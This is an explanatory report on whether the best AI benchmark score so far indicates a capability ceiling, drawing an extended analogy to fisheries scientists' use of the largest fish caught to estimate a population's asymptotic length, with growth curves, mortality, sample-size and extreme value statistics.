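# Whether the best AI score so far shows a capability ceiling: what fisheries science learned from its largest fish

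## What the largest observation and the ceiling each measure

People who argue about how far artificial intelligence (AI) can go often start from the best result to date. If the highest score any system has reached on a hard test is 60%, and the newest systems do no better, they may conclude that the limit is near 60%.

The inference is rarely stated that directly, but looser versions are common. After OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* judged it only marginally better than earlier models at some uses and worse at others. A month later, EDUCAUSE's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) suggested that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might be nearing their limits. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI finds that scaling (building larger models with more data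 and computing power) is hitting limits. Some of these claims may have other grounds, such as cost or a shortage of training data, but how much the best result can show by itself is a separate question.

Fisheries scientists have long made a similar inference, using the largest fish in a catch to estimate the length at which growth in the population levels off. A standard manual by Sparre and Venema advised, "You may simply use the largest fish." *How reliable are the Powell-Wetherall plot method and the maximum-length approach?* (Schwamborn, 2018) quotes that advice and concludes that the two lengths have no fixed relationship. No published work appears to apply that lesson to AI scores. The comparison is this report's own, and the analogy still needs to be tested because some steps of the fisheries failure may recur with AI and others may not.

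### The growth curve

Fisheries scientists usually describe the growth of a population with one equation, the von Bertalanffy growth curve:

L(t) = L∞(1 − e^(−K(t − t0)))

L(t) is the mean length of the fish at age t. *Growth by length and weight*, part of a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sets out the simple assumption behind the curve. When fish's growth rate is plotted against their length, the points often fall close to a straight line that slopes downward. The length at which this line reaches zero growth is the asymptotic length, L∞. The growth rate is K(L∞ − L), so a fish grows in proportion to the difference between L∞ and its current length. Solving that equation for length at each age gives the curve.

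Take a population with L∞ = 100 cm, K = 0.3 per year and t0 = 0. The mean lengths are:

- at age 1, 100 × (1 − e^(−0.3)) = 25.9 cm
- at age 3, 100 × (1 − e^(−0.9)) = 59.3 cm
- at age 10, 100 × (1 − e^(−3)) = 95.0 cm

Each year the average fish grows by about 26% of the difference between its current length and 100 cm. It grows 25.9 cm in the first year and 1.3 cm in the eleventh. The mean length is 99.8 cm by age 20 and never quite reaches 100 cm.

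K, the growth coefficient, sets that yearly share, so a higher K does not necessarily mean more centimetres of growth per year. Fish in a population with K = 1 and L∞ = 20 cm cover 63% of the remaining distance every year, yet they average only 12.6 cm at age one, about half the length of one-year-olds in the first example. According to FishBase, an online database of fish biology, conditions in the wild commonly lead fish either to grow rapidly toward a small size or slowly toward a large one.

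The last parameter, t0, shifts the curve along the age axis. It is the age at which a fish would have had zero length if it had always grown according to the equation. It is usually negative, and FishBase calls it "non-biological". Changing t0 from 0 to −0.5 in the first example raises the mean length at age 1 from 25.9 to 36.2 cm but does not change L∞.

### Why L∞ is not a size limit

L∞ is an average. FAO's *Methods for Obtaining Growth Parameters from Length-Frequency Data of Tropical Fish* defines it as the mean length the fish would reach if they grew to a very old age, "indefinitely, in fact". Schwamborn defines it as the mean length of a theoretical cohort with infinite age and zero mortality. No such cohort exists, so L∞ can't be measured directly and has to be calculated.

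L∞ is the average asymptotic length of the fish in a population, so individual fish can grow longer than L∞. Suppose the asymptotes of individual fish follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. L∞ would be 100 cm, but given enough time, half of the fish would pass 100 cm and about one in six would pass 110 cm. FAO's account of the straight-line plot describes L∞ as the point "beyond which the fish will not grow", which holds for a fish that follows the average curve exactly, but not for every fish in the population.

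L_max is simply the length of the largest individual observed in a given sample or record, but sources differ on which sample or record they use. Schwamborn uses the largest individual in one dataset. FAO uses the largest fish reported from a well-sampled stock, preferably from a time when fishing was still light, while FishBase lists a value for a whole species. Heather, Munch and Audzijonyte's *fishmax*, a paper on estimating maximum body size, adds that the published figure is sometimes an average of several of the largest fish. An L_max is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it is.

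In practice, fisheries scientists use L_max to estimate and check L∞. When growth measurements lie too close together to yield a sensible L∞, FAO's chapter on tropical fish suggests calculating a substitute from L_max. It writes this substitute as L(∞) to distinguish it from a value that comes from growth data. FishBase marks any record in which L∞ differs from L_max by more than 30% of L_max. Both practices assume that scientists can learn a good deal from the length of one fish about L∞, a mean length that no group of fish will ever reach.

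### The best score and the running maximum

The AI counterpart of a catch record is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a percentage correct. Developers and outside testers run models on it and publish the results. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), calling a model state of the art is almost always a claim about benchmark scores, which also appear in press releases and regulatory filings.

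The best observed score is the highest result any AI system has achieved on a benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the running maximum of these scores over time the "frontier envelope". If five models score 40, 55, 50, 62 and 60% in order of release, the running maximum is 40, 55, 55, 62 and 62%. The running maximum cannot fall, and it can stay flat because new models are weaker or because nobody tested any.

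A score also depends on the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time that testers choose. One attempt without tools and a hundred attempts with a calculator are different measurements, even of the same model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration. The best observed score is therefore the result of one model under one set-up, much as L_max is the length of one fish in one sample.

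### Three capability ceilings

"Capability ceiling" can mean the highest performance possible for one model, for one method on a given budget, or for AI in general. A writer can switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument without anyone noticing.

A single model's ceiling is what it could do if people used it as well as possible. Testers look for this ceiling when they check whether a model could be dangerous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as a score that reflects what a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with better prompts, more computing time or further training. It acknowledges that testers have no clear point at which to stop, because there will always be some way to improve the result. Further training also changes the model, so the line between using a model well and building a new one is unclear.

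Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, try to estimate a narrower version of this ceiling: how well one fixed model would perform with the best possible prompt. Their method is probably the closest in AI research to the fisheries problem, since it borrows a tool that ecologists use to count animals. They run several separate searches for short prompt fragments that improve the model's performance. The larger the share of fragments that turn up only once, the more remain to be found. With f1 fragments seen once and f2 seen twice, the estimated number still missing is f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), so 10 seen once and 5 seen twice would suggest that at least seven or eight are missing. They then fit a curve to the performance gained from the fragments found so far and extend it to the estimated total. As they acknowledge, this covers only what their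 own searches could have found, and a different kind of search might find something better.

In the second meaning, the method and budget are fixed, but the individual model can vary. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) define a "capability boundary" of this kind in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. It is the score that 98% of finished models are expected to score at or below, given the amount of computing used in their initial training. They deliberately don't use the single highest score, because every family of models has outliers. Their boundary describes models built with current practice, and they note that the true boundary could be higher if a better recipe is rare in the data.

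A related ceiling fixes the method but lets the budget grow without limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, study reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards correct answers. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they describe the success rate R after an amount of computing C as

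R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start, C_mid is the amount of computing that delivers half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A is the level the curve approaches as computing grows, so it corresponds to L∞ for fish. With R0 = 20% and A = 60%, the model reaches 40% at C_mid and then slowly approaches 60%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calls this level the "RL ceiling", the performance a model would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning. "Unlimited" applies only to computing. A different base model or training method has its own curve.

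The ceiling for AI in general, by contrast, covers every system anyone could build, including ones that use methods nobody has invented. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about predicting when trends will flatten, offers a parallel in airspeed records. Propeller aircraft improved until they reached their limit, but that was not the limit of flight, because jets replaced them and the record kept rising. According to the essay, the record eventually stopped at about 3,500 km/h partly because nobody had enough economic reason to develop the next technology, so even a record that has stood for decades may not mark a physical limit.

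For any one task, the ceiling for AI in general is at least as high as the ceiling for any single model or method, so someone who says the limit is about 60% needs to say which ceiling they mean.

### The test has a ceiling too

A benchmark also sets a test ceiling, the highest score it allows, which is 100% at most and lower if some questions are faulty. If the answer key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95% because of errors in the key, not a limit of the system.

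Scores can bunch up well before that point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With the slope of the curve set to 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model four units above it scores 98%, so the first two units add 38 points and the next two add only 10. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore warns that slower gains near 100% do not prove that AI progress is stalling. The benchmark may instead be saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

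### How well the two fields match

L_max corresponds fairly well to the best observed score, since each is the largest value sampled so far. L∞ corresponds less closely to a capability ceiling, because L∞ is a mean that individual fish may exceed, while a ceiling is a maximum. A fish longer than L∞ is therefore unremarkable, but a valid score above a supposed AI ceiling means that the estimate of the ceiling was too low. The boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimate is an exception, since it allows about 2% of models to score above it.

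## Why the largest fish can lie below or above the asymptotic length

Fitting a growth curve requires the ages of fish, which are hard to determine. Someone has to count growth rings in scales, spines or ear bones, which is slow and prone to error. Froese, Palomares and Pauly (2000), in *Estimation of Life History Key Facts of Fishes*, estimated that about 7,000 fish species are used by people or threatened by environmental damage. Biologists knew basic facts such as growth and size at maturity for fewer than 2,000 of them. A record of the largest specimen exists for nearly every species, so estimating L∞ from L_max would save a lot of work.

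### How the shortcut became standard

Pauly (1980), in *A selection of simple methods for the assessment of tropical fish stocks*, wrote the shortcut as a formula:

L∞ ≈ L_max / 0.95

The oldest fish in a stock generally reach about 95% of their asymptotic length (L∞), an observation that Pauly credits to earlier work by Taylor and Beverton. By this rule, if the largest fish is 95 cm long, L∞ is about 100 cm. The foreword to Pauly's text asks students not to follow its methods blindly.

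Other advice was looser. Wetherall and two colleagues, whom Schwamborn quotes, recommended in 1987 that scientists take the largest fish from a small sample and the average of the ten largest from a big one. Froese and Binohlan (2000), in *Empirical relationships to estimate asymptotic length, length at first maturity*, replaced the fixed ratio with a regression, a line fitted to data from many species:

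log L∞ = 0.044 + 0.9841 × log L_max

The formula uses base-10 logarithms and lengths in centimetres. Nadia, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating biometric indices for Indian Gagata, Gagata cenia*, measured 725 small catfish from the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The longest was 8.5 cm, and they used the formula to calculate an L∞ of 9.09 cm. This confirms the units, because entering the same length in millimetres would give 87.6 mm, or 8.8 cm.

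The two formulas usually give similar estimates of L∞. For a largest fish of 10 cm, Pauly's rule gives 10.5 cm and the regression gives 10.7 cm. For one of 100 cm, they give 105 and 103 cm. Both estimates are slightly above L_max for almost any fish, since the regression only drops below L_max at lengths of nearly 6 metres.

The shortcut is still in use. On the "Key Facts" pages of FishBase, the regression supplies L∞ whenever the database holds no growth study for a species, as Froese and colleagues explain. Froese (2022), in *Estimating somatic growth of fishes from maximum age or maturity*, took L∞ as 1.05 times L_max to produce the first growth estimates for 110 species. One of them is a grouper from Kuwait, *Epinephelus polylepis*, whose largest recorded fish of 74 cm gives an L∞ of 77.7 cm. FishBase's *Growth parameters for Epinephelus polylepis* now lists that 77.7 cm among the growth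 data for the species. (It also gives the species' maximum length as 61 cm, so the L_max on the page and the L_max behind the estimate are not even the same fish.)

FishBase checks each L∞ against L_max, but an L∞ calculated from L_max will nearly always pass, however the fish grow. Some of the agreement between the two lengths in the database therefore results from the calculation itself.

An error in L∞ also affects other estimates, including K, which measures how quickly a fish approaches that length. Pauly gives data on three tagged parrotfish that averaged 21.8 cm in length and grew about 16 cm a year. Since the growth rate is K(L∞ − L), an L∞ of 50 cm implies K = 0.57 per year and an L∞ of 40 cm implies K = 0.88. Lowering L∞ by a fifth therefore raises the estimate of K by about 55%. Nadia and colleagues used their estimate of 9.09 cm, which depended partly on the length of one catfish,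 to calculate an optimum length for catching the fish, and recommended that fishers take those between 6.0 and 6.5 cm.

### How mortality keeps the largest fish below L∞

Most fish die long before they get near their asymptotic length. How many get close depends on how fast they die compared with how fast they grow.

Suppose that t0 = 0 and that the total death rate Z is the same at every age. A fish on the average growth curve reaches 95% of L∞ when

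1 − e^(−Kt) = 0.95

so e^(−Kt) = 0.05 and t = 3.0/K. With K = 0.3 per year, that takes ten years. Out of N0 fish at the start, N0 × e^(−Zt) are still alive at age t. Putting in the age just found, the share that lives to reach 95% of L∞ is

e^(−Z × 3.0/K) = 0.05^(Z/K)

The chance of reaching that length depends only on the ratio Z/K, so a short-lived fish that grows fast and a long-lived fish that grows slowly have the same chance if their ratios are equal. By the same steps, the share that reaches any other fraction p of L∞ is (1 − p)^(Z/K). Setting this share to one in 10,000 and solving for p gives the length, as a fraction of L∞, that only one fish in 10,000 lives to reach.

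| Z/K | Share that reaches 95% of L∞ | Length that one fish in 10,000 lives to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.99% of L∞ |
| 2 | 0.25% | 99% of L∞ |
| 3 | about 1 in 8,000 | 95% of L∞ |
| 5 | about 3 in 10 million | 84% of L∞ |
| 7 | about 1 in 1.3 billion | 73% of L∞ |

For 10,000 fish, then, Pauly's rule is about right when Z/K is 3. If Z/K is 7, the largest fish is likely to be somewhere near 73% of L∞, and dividing by 0.95 only brings the estimate up to 77%. (A different number of fish would change the last column, which is the subject of the next section.)

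Fishing makes it less likely that a fish will live long enough to get close to L∞. Z is the sum of the death rates from natural causes and from fishing, so if a fishery kills as many fish as natural causes do, Z doubles. In a stock whose natural death rate is 1.5 times K, about 1.1% of fish would live to reach 95% of L∞ without fishing. With Z doubled, about 0.0125% would, or roughly one ninetieth as many. The fish still grow the same way, but the largest one in the catch will probably be smaller. This is why Pauly wanted an L_max from a time when fishing was still light.

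Schwamborn points out that this error is most likely to affect the species in most trouble. In a slow-growing, heavily fished population, the largest fish is likely to be much shorter than L∞. Scientists who use its length as the asymptotic length will set L∞ too low and K too high, and may then overestimate how much fishing the stock can withstand.

The derivation assumes that the death rate is constant with age. Real death rates vary with age and are often far higher for larvae than for adults, so it is safer to start the count at a later age. The derivation also assumes that every fish follows the average growth curve. If that were true, no fish could grow past L∞, but many do.

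### How individual variation lifts it above L∞

L∞ is an average of individual asymptotes. Suppose these follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. About one fish in 740 would then have an asymptote of 14.5 cm or more, which is at least three standard deviations above the mean.

A fish with a 14.5 cm asymptote also doesn't need to live long to set a record. If it has the same K as the other fish, it passes 10 cm when 1 − e^(−Kt) = 10/14.5, at age 1.17/K. With K = 0.6 per year, that is just under two years, whereas an average fish takes five years to reach 9.5 cm. At Z/K = 2, nearly 10% of fish with a 14.5 cm asymptote live long enough to pass 10 cm, while only 0.25% of average fish live to reach 9.5 cm. The longest fish in a sample may well be a middle-aged one with an unusually large asymptote, in which case its length is weak evidence of the average fish's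 asymptotic length.

The strength of this effect depends on how much individuals differ, which biologists don't know well. Schwamborn considered spreads of 5 to 30%, based partly on laboratory rearing experiments, and called his values conservative because other researchers had reported more than 40%. But he also cites a compilation in which a spread of 7 to 9% in length among fish of the same age was at the upper end for exploited stocks. At 7%, the fish three standard deviations above the mean approaches only 12.1 cm. He argues that lengths at a given age can understate the true variation, because predators tend to remove the small fish and fishing removes the large ones, so the old fish that remain are more alike than the original population was. That seems plausible, but the range of possible values is still wide.

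Pauly's notes include a catch of about 3,800 yellow-striped goatfish from Manila Bay that shows both effects. L∞ was 23.1 cm, K was 0.59 and Z was estimated at 3.60, so Z/K was about 6. At that mortality rate, fewer than two in a million fish that had already reached 12.5 cm, the most common length in the catch, would survive to 95% of L∞ if they all followed the average growth curve. Yet two of the 3,800 were longer than that, and one, at about 23.5 cm, was longer than L∞.

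If those growth figures are right, the largest goatfish was within 2% of L∞, so the shortcut would have given a good estimate. But the two lengths were close only because the effects of heavy mortality and individual variation happened to offset each other. A change in fishing could have made the estimate less accurate without any change in how goatfish grow.

### Schwamborn's simulated populations

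Nobody knows the true L∞ of a real fish population, so it is hard to tell how far off an estimate is. Schwamborn therefore simulated populations on a computer and set their L∞ himself, always at 10 cm. The choice of 10 doesn't matter, since L∞ only sets the scale.

Each run of Schwamborn's main model followed 10,000 individual fish, month by month, for ten simulated years. Every fish grew along a von Bertalanffy curve, but growth and mortality varied between individuals. K ranged from 0.6 to 2 per year, and Z/K from 0.8 to 7. He let the population settle until less than 1% of the fish came from the first generation, then took monthly samples of 200 to 500 fish over the last year. In the whole study he analysed more than 2,000 populations and over 20 million individual growth histories. Much of that work tested another method, the Powell-Wetherall plot, which a later section covers.

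L∞ was 10 cm throughout, but L_max ran from less than 7 cm to more than 20 cm. The populations fell into a pattern that the two effects above would predict:

- Where the sample was large and individual asymptotes varied by more than about 15%, L_max was always much higher than L∞.
- Where growth was slow and Z/K was very high, L_max was always far below L∞.
- With some combinations in between, L_max and L∞ were equal.

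Simple arithmetic also gives roughly these extremes. At Z/K = 7, one in 10,000 fish with average growth survives long enough to reach 7.3 cm. With a 30% spread in asymptotic length, a fish three and a half standard deviations above the mean grows toward 20.5 cm.

Bad sampling can't explain the mismatch. Schwamborn counted every fish in the three populations he plots as examples, and those populations had no seasons, no good or bad years, and no large fish that escaped the net or swam elsewhere. Real catches are also affected by all of these.

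Neither formula recovers the true L∞ of 10 cm from a largest fish of 7 cm or 20 cm. Pauly's rule gives 7.4 cm and the regression gives 7.5 cm for the 7 cm fish, and both give 21.1 cm for the 20 cm fish.

A better formula for calculating L∞ from L_max alone would not solve the problem. L∞ only sets the scale, so multiplying every length in a population by the same factor leaves the ratio of L_max to L∞ unchanged. If every length in the population with the 20 cm fish were halved, L_max would be 10 cm and L∞ would be 5 cm. If the population with the 7 cm fish were scaled up until its largest fish was 10 cm, L∞ would be 14.3 cm. A largest fish of 10 cm is therefore compatible with an L∞ anywhere from 5 to 14 cm, and narrowing that range would require separate information about mortality, variation and sample size. A best AI score poses the same difficulty if it also depends on several things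 besides the ceiling.

Schwamborn chose his simulation inputs to cover a wide span of conditions, so the range of L_max values he found doesn't indicate the typical error. The simulations can't show how often real populations are near the extremes.

Mathews and Samuel (1990), in *The relationship between maximum and asymptotic length in fishes*, used growth curves and other data on fishes from Kuwait to argue that the maximum length in a population does not reliably approximate its asymptotic length. Eight years later, Sparre and Venema's manual still recommended using the largest fish to estimate asymptotic length.

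### Where the shortcut works

The people who use these formulas mostly know they are rough. Froese calls his 2022 results preliminary and advises users to collect proper data on size and age, using his figures as a starting point. The rule is sometimes fairly accurate. For cod in the western Baltic, a largest fish of 106 cm implies an L∞ of about 111 cm (Froese gives 114 cm). An independent study based on several years of survey data had estimated 119 cm.

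A regression across many species can also be right on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. That makes it useful for comparing hundreds of species at once, but it can be wrong when applied to a single population.

Such comparisons can hide large individual errors because they cover such a wide range of sizes. The species in Froese's 2022 tables run from a reef fish 2.1 cm long to a giant manta ray 680 cm across, about a 325-fold range. On a logarithmic graph covering that range, a 30% error in L∞ moves a point by about 5% of the graph's width. Since L_max and L∞ are both much larger in big species than in small ones, the points will lie close to a line even if the formula is badly wrong for many species.

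For *Tandanus tandanus*, an Australian freshwater catfish, for example, FishBase's *Growth parameters for Tandanus tandanus* gives a maximum length of 90 cm and two estimates of L∞: 59.6 cm for the Gwydir River and 110 cm for an unnamed place in Australia. From the maximum length, the regression predicts an L∞ of 93 cm, which is 56% above the first estimate and 16% below the second. Either estimate could be wrong. The lower one falls just outside the range that FishBase considers safe, but that range is based on L_max, so falling outside it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

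One problem is that the record for a species may come from a different population. Froese and colleagues warn FishBase users that this can make estimates of L∞ unrealistically high. In Froese's tables, the largest *Cephalopholis miniata*, a reef grouper, was 34 cm in Kuwait and 47.5 cm on the Great Barrier Reef. Applying the rule to the species record gives an L∞ of 49.9 cm for the Kuwait population, while applying it to the largest Kuwait fish gives 35.7 cm. Even the local estimate doesn't show whether groupers in Kuwait grow toward a shorter length or die sooner.

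The best case for the shortcut comes from lizards. In the genus *Anolis*, the largest individual in a sample gives almost exactly the same asymptotic size as a growth curve fitted to measurements from the field. Three conditions make this work:

- At least some adults in the population are close to their final size.
- A sample of reasonable size is likely to contain a largest individual that is near the average asymptotic size for its sex.
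- Individuals of the same sex differ little in their asymptotic size.

The first condition rules out populations in which nearly every animal dies young, like Schwamborn's slow growers with a high Z/K. The second requires a balanced sample size, because a sample can be too small to include a fully grown animal or large enough to include an abnormally large one. The third rules out populations in which a few exceptionally large animals determine the maximum length. Treating the sexes separately also matters, because if males grow much larger than females, the largest animal overall doesn't show how large females grow.

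*Anolis limifrons* meets all three conditions, and the method's success in related species suggests that biologists can sometimes test it on one species and extend it to others. The conditions are harder to check for an unfamiliar population. Biologists need data on growth and survival to show that adults get close to their final size and that those final sizes are similar, and with enough of those data they can fit the growth curve directly.

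## How the largest observation grows with the number of observations

The largest fish in a big catch will usually be longer than the largest in a small catch, even if both catches come from the same population. This is because each extra fish is another chance to find an exceptional one, and the same is true of lizards.

### The formula for a sample maximum

Let F(x) be the share of fish in a population that are no longer than x. The largest of n fish is no longer than x only if all n of them are. If the fish are independent random draws, the chances multiply:

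P(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)^n

Suppose lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. About one fish in 740 is then longer than 130 cm. The chance that a sample of n fish contains at least one that long is 1 − F(130)^n, which is 1.3% for 10 fish, 13% for 100, 74% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000.

The formula also determines the expected length of the largest fish, which is the average largest length over many samples of the same size. This average has no exact formula for a bell curve, so Gwern computes it numerically in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. It is 1.539 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws and 2.508 for 100, or 115 and 125 cm here. For larger samples, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) approximates the expected gap between the smallest and largest values. Adding half that gap to the mean gives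 the last two expected lengths listed below, accurate to within 2 mm.

| Fish measured | Expected largest | Range that holds the largest in 80% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115.4 cm | 108–123 cm |
| 100 | 125.1 cm | 120–131 cm |
| 1,000 | 132.4 cm | 128–137 cm |
| 10,000 | 138.5 cm | 135–143 cm |

Every row describes the same population, but Pauly's rule, which estimates L∞ by dividing the largest length by 0.95, would give 121 cm from the expected largest of 10 fish and 146 cm from the expected largest of 10,000.

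Each tenfold increase in sample size adds less to the expected maximum than the one before: 10 cm, then 7, then 6. For 10 billion draws, Gwern lists an expected maximum of 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, or 164 cm. A bell curve has no upper limit, so the record could keep rising indefinitely, but a graph of record length against the number of fish caught would appear to level off.

New records also become rarer as more fish are measured. After 1,000 fish, the next 1,000 have an even chance of including a longer one, because the longest of all 2,000 is equally likely to be in either half. A 90% chance of a new record requires measuring 9,000 fish after the first 1,000. It is therefore normal for the maximum to stay the same for long stretches even where no limit exists, and the best score from repeated attempts by AI models can do so too.

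The formula assumes that each fish is an independent draw, which is often untrue of real catches. If fish swam in schools of ten and every fish in a school had the same length, 1,000 fish would amount to only 100 independent draws, and the expected length of the largest fish would fall from 132 to 125 cm. Real schools are less uniform, so the effect should be smaller.

The oldest age recorded for a species also tends to rise with the number of fish sampled. Fisheries scientists often estimate a species' natural death rate from its oldest known fish, using formulas based on many species. According to *Modeling the effects of sample size on natural mortality estimates*, the maximum ages behind those formulas came from samples of a few thousand fish or fewer, while a recent assessment of black sea bass off the southeastern United States had over 120,000. If fish die at a constant rate of 0.3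 per year, the expected age of the oldest fish is about 29 years in a sample of 3,000 and about 41 in a sample of 120,000. Putting the second age into a formula built on small samples would probably give too low a death rate.

### Counting large marlin

Outside such examples, populations change, and a record can stall because the largest animals have become scarcer. In October 2014 the Atlantic angling record for blue marlin was still a 636 kg fish caught in 1992, despite "remarkable increases in technology and effort" (Goodyear 2015, *Understanding Maximum Size in the Catch*). But the average size of marlin in the catch showed no clear trend, and one scientist had used this to argue that assessments showing a major decline in the stock were wrong.

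Goodyear's model of a hypothetical Atlantic marlin stock shows how average size can hold steady while the largest fish disappear. It treats males and females separately because females grow much larger. The model divides each sex into 2,001 growth types, from five standard deviations below the average length to five above, and a fish keeps its type for life. It tracks the fish weekly up to age 100. Once marlin reach 100 cm, measured from the lower jaw to the fork of the tail, fishing kills them at the same rate whatever their age or sex.

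NZ50, the measure Goodyear proposes, is the smallest number of fish that gives a random sample an even chance of including one of a stated size or larger. Goodyear estimated it by simulation, with a million sets of random samples, but the formula for a maximum gives almost the same answer. Setting F(x)^n to 0.5 gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln F(x)

which is roughly 0.69 divided by the share of fish above the stated size.

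In the unfished stock, a sample of about 224 marlin (the NZ50) has an even chance of including one at least 350 cm long, which means that about one marlin in 320 is that long. Anglers call a fish of this size, which weighs around 470 kg, a "grander". The next table shows what happens as fishing reduces the stock, assuming that natural causes kill marlin at a rate of 0.10 per year, Goodyear's best estimate.

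| Decline in the stock | Mean length in the catch | Fall in mean length | Fish needed for an even chance of a 350 cm marlin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 cm | – | 224 | – |
| 25% | 224 cm | 1.6% | 320 | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 218 cm | 4.1% | 611 | 2.7 times |
| 67% | 212 cm | 6.8% | 1,457 | 6.5 times |
| 75% | 208 cm | 8.7% | 3,152 | 14 times |
| 90% | 195 cm | 14.3% | over 100,000 | about 500 times |

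Marlin grow the same way in every row, but with more fishing, fewer live long enough to become giants. At the natural death rate in the table, about 8% of marlin survive 25 years, and if fishing kills them at the same rate, that falls to 0.7%. The mean size changes much less because young marlin grow very fast, so the many young fish in the catch are already large.

The exact numbers are less certain than the pattern. The natural death rate of blue marlin is not well known. If it is 0.20 per year, it would take 611 fish from the unfished stock to have an even chance of finding a grander, and a 75% decline would multiply that number by about 60 instead of 14. The results also depend on how the very largest fish grow, and data on their growth are scarce.

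A companion paper, Goodyear's *NZ50 A New Metric for Maximum Size in the Catch* (2015), varies only the sample size. In a stock at half its unfished number, the median length of the largest marlin is 218 cm for a sample of one, 292 cm for 10, 330 cm for 100, 363 cm for 1,000, 387 cm for 10,000 and 407 cm for 100,000. The model has a longest possible fish, because its growth types stop at five standard deviations above the average, but going from 50,000 to 100,000 fish still raised the median by 6 cm.

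Goodyear would rather track a stock by counting the fish above a large size threshold than by recording the maximum. The maximum depends on one fish, and a few very large fish may survive by luck even under heavy fishing. In a random sample of 3,000 marlin from the unfished stock, about nine would be at least 350 cm long. After a 75% decline, the expected number falls to 0.7, but nearly half of such samples would contain at least one. A maximum of at least 350 cm could therefore easily come from either stock, but a sample with nine such fish would almost certainly not come from the depleted one.

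The share of fish above a threshold is also easier to compare across samples of different sizes than the maximum is. Measuring more fish makes the estimated share above 350 cm more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, while the maximum tends to rise. Goodyear acknowledges that this advantage fades if the threshold is very high, because the count then also depends mostly on chance.

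Fossil collections are an extreme case of small samples. Mallon and Hone (2024), in *Estimation of maximum body size in fossil species*, simulated a population of 140 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* and included the losses that limit the fossil record. They consider it highly unlikely that scientists will sample the extremes of body size in living species, and even less likely in fossils. By the formula for NZ50, scientists need 69 random specimens for an even chance of finding at least one animal from the largest 1%, and almost 7,000 for one from the largest 0.01%.

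### Whether there is an endpoint to find

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest or smallest values in samples. Some distributions have no upper limit, so there may be no true limit to estimate from the largest values in a sample.

The theory's central theorem describes the maximum of a very large sample. The maximum changes with n, so statisticians first shift and rescale it to cancel that change. If its distribution then settles into a fixed shape, the shape must belong to one of three families. A single number, the shape parameter ξ, tells them apart, as *Socio-economic constraints to maximum human lifespan* (2018) sets out:

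- Fréchet (ξ above 0): the distribution has a heavy tail and no upper limit. The expected maximum grows as a power of n, according to *Generative models versus underlying symmetries to explain biological pattern* (2014). If that power is 0.25, each tenfold increase in sample size multiplies the maximum by about 1.8.
- Gumbel (ξ = 0): this family includes the bell curve and the constant death rate in the sea bass example. Neither has an upper limit, but the maximum grows slowly. With a constant death rate, each tenfold increase adds the same number of years. (A few distributions in this family do have a limit.)
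- Reversed Weibull (ξ below 0): the distribution has a finite endpoint. If every length between 0 and 200 cm were equally common, the expected largest fish would be 182 cm in a sample of 10, 198 cm in a sample of 100 and 199.8 cm in a sample of 1,000.

Before estimating a limit, then, an analyst needs evidence that ξ is negative. A common way to estimate ξ uses every observation above a high threshold u. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity*, apply it to human lifespans. In this model, the chance that an observation above u exceeds it by more than t is

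(1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale. If ξ is negative, the chance falls to zero at the endpoint, u − σ/ξ.

The endpoint is very sensitive to ξ. With u = 120 cm and σ = 5 cm, it is 145 cm if ξ is −0.2, 170 cm if ξ is −0.1 and 220 cm if ξ is −0.05. If ξ is 0, there is no endpoint. But these four values of ξ give similar counts within the range of the data. Out of 100 fish longer than 120 cm, we would expect 8, 11, 12 and 14 to be longer than 130 cm, and chance alone can easily change such a count by three. A modest sample therefore leaves the endpoint very uncertain.

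A large sample can give a precise but wrong answer. Zarfaty, Barkai and Kessler (2020) note in *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics* that, for the Gumbel family, the maximum approaches its limiting shape only at a logarithmic rate as the sample grows. Until it gets close, a negative ξ may fit better than the true value of zero. Belzile and colleagues describe an approximation for this effect. Applied to the bell curve above, it gives a ξ of about −0.16 and an endpoint of 147 cm for fish longer than 120 cm, and −0.09 and 165 cm for fish longer than 130 cm. The bell curve has no upper limit, so both endpoints are spurious. A catch of 10 million would include about 13 fish longer than 147 cm, but a catch of 1,000 would probably include none, so the error would likely go unnoticed.

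Human lifespans show the same effect. In Dutch records of about 305,000 people who died at 92 or older, Belzile and colleagues found that the estimate of ξ rose steadily as they raised the threshold. The risk of death increases up to at least age 105, so a fit based mostly on deaths at around 100 projects that increase forward and produces a finite limit. In validated data on older people, the risk seems to level off at about 109. Belzile and colleagues conclude that any limit is well beyond the longest reliably recorded life, about 122 years. Their 95% confidence intervals for the limit start at around 130 years, and their best estimates usually imply no limit.

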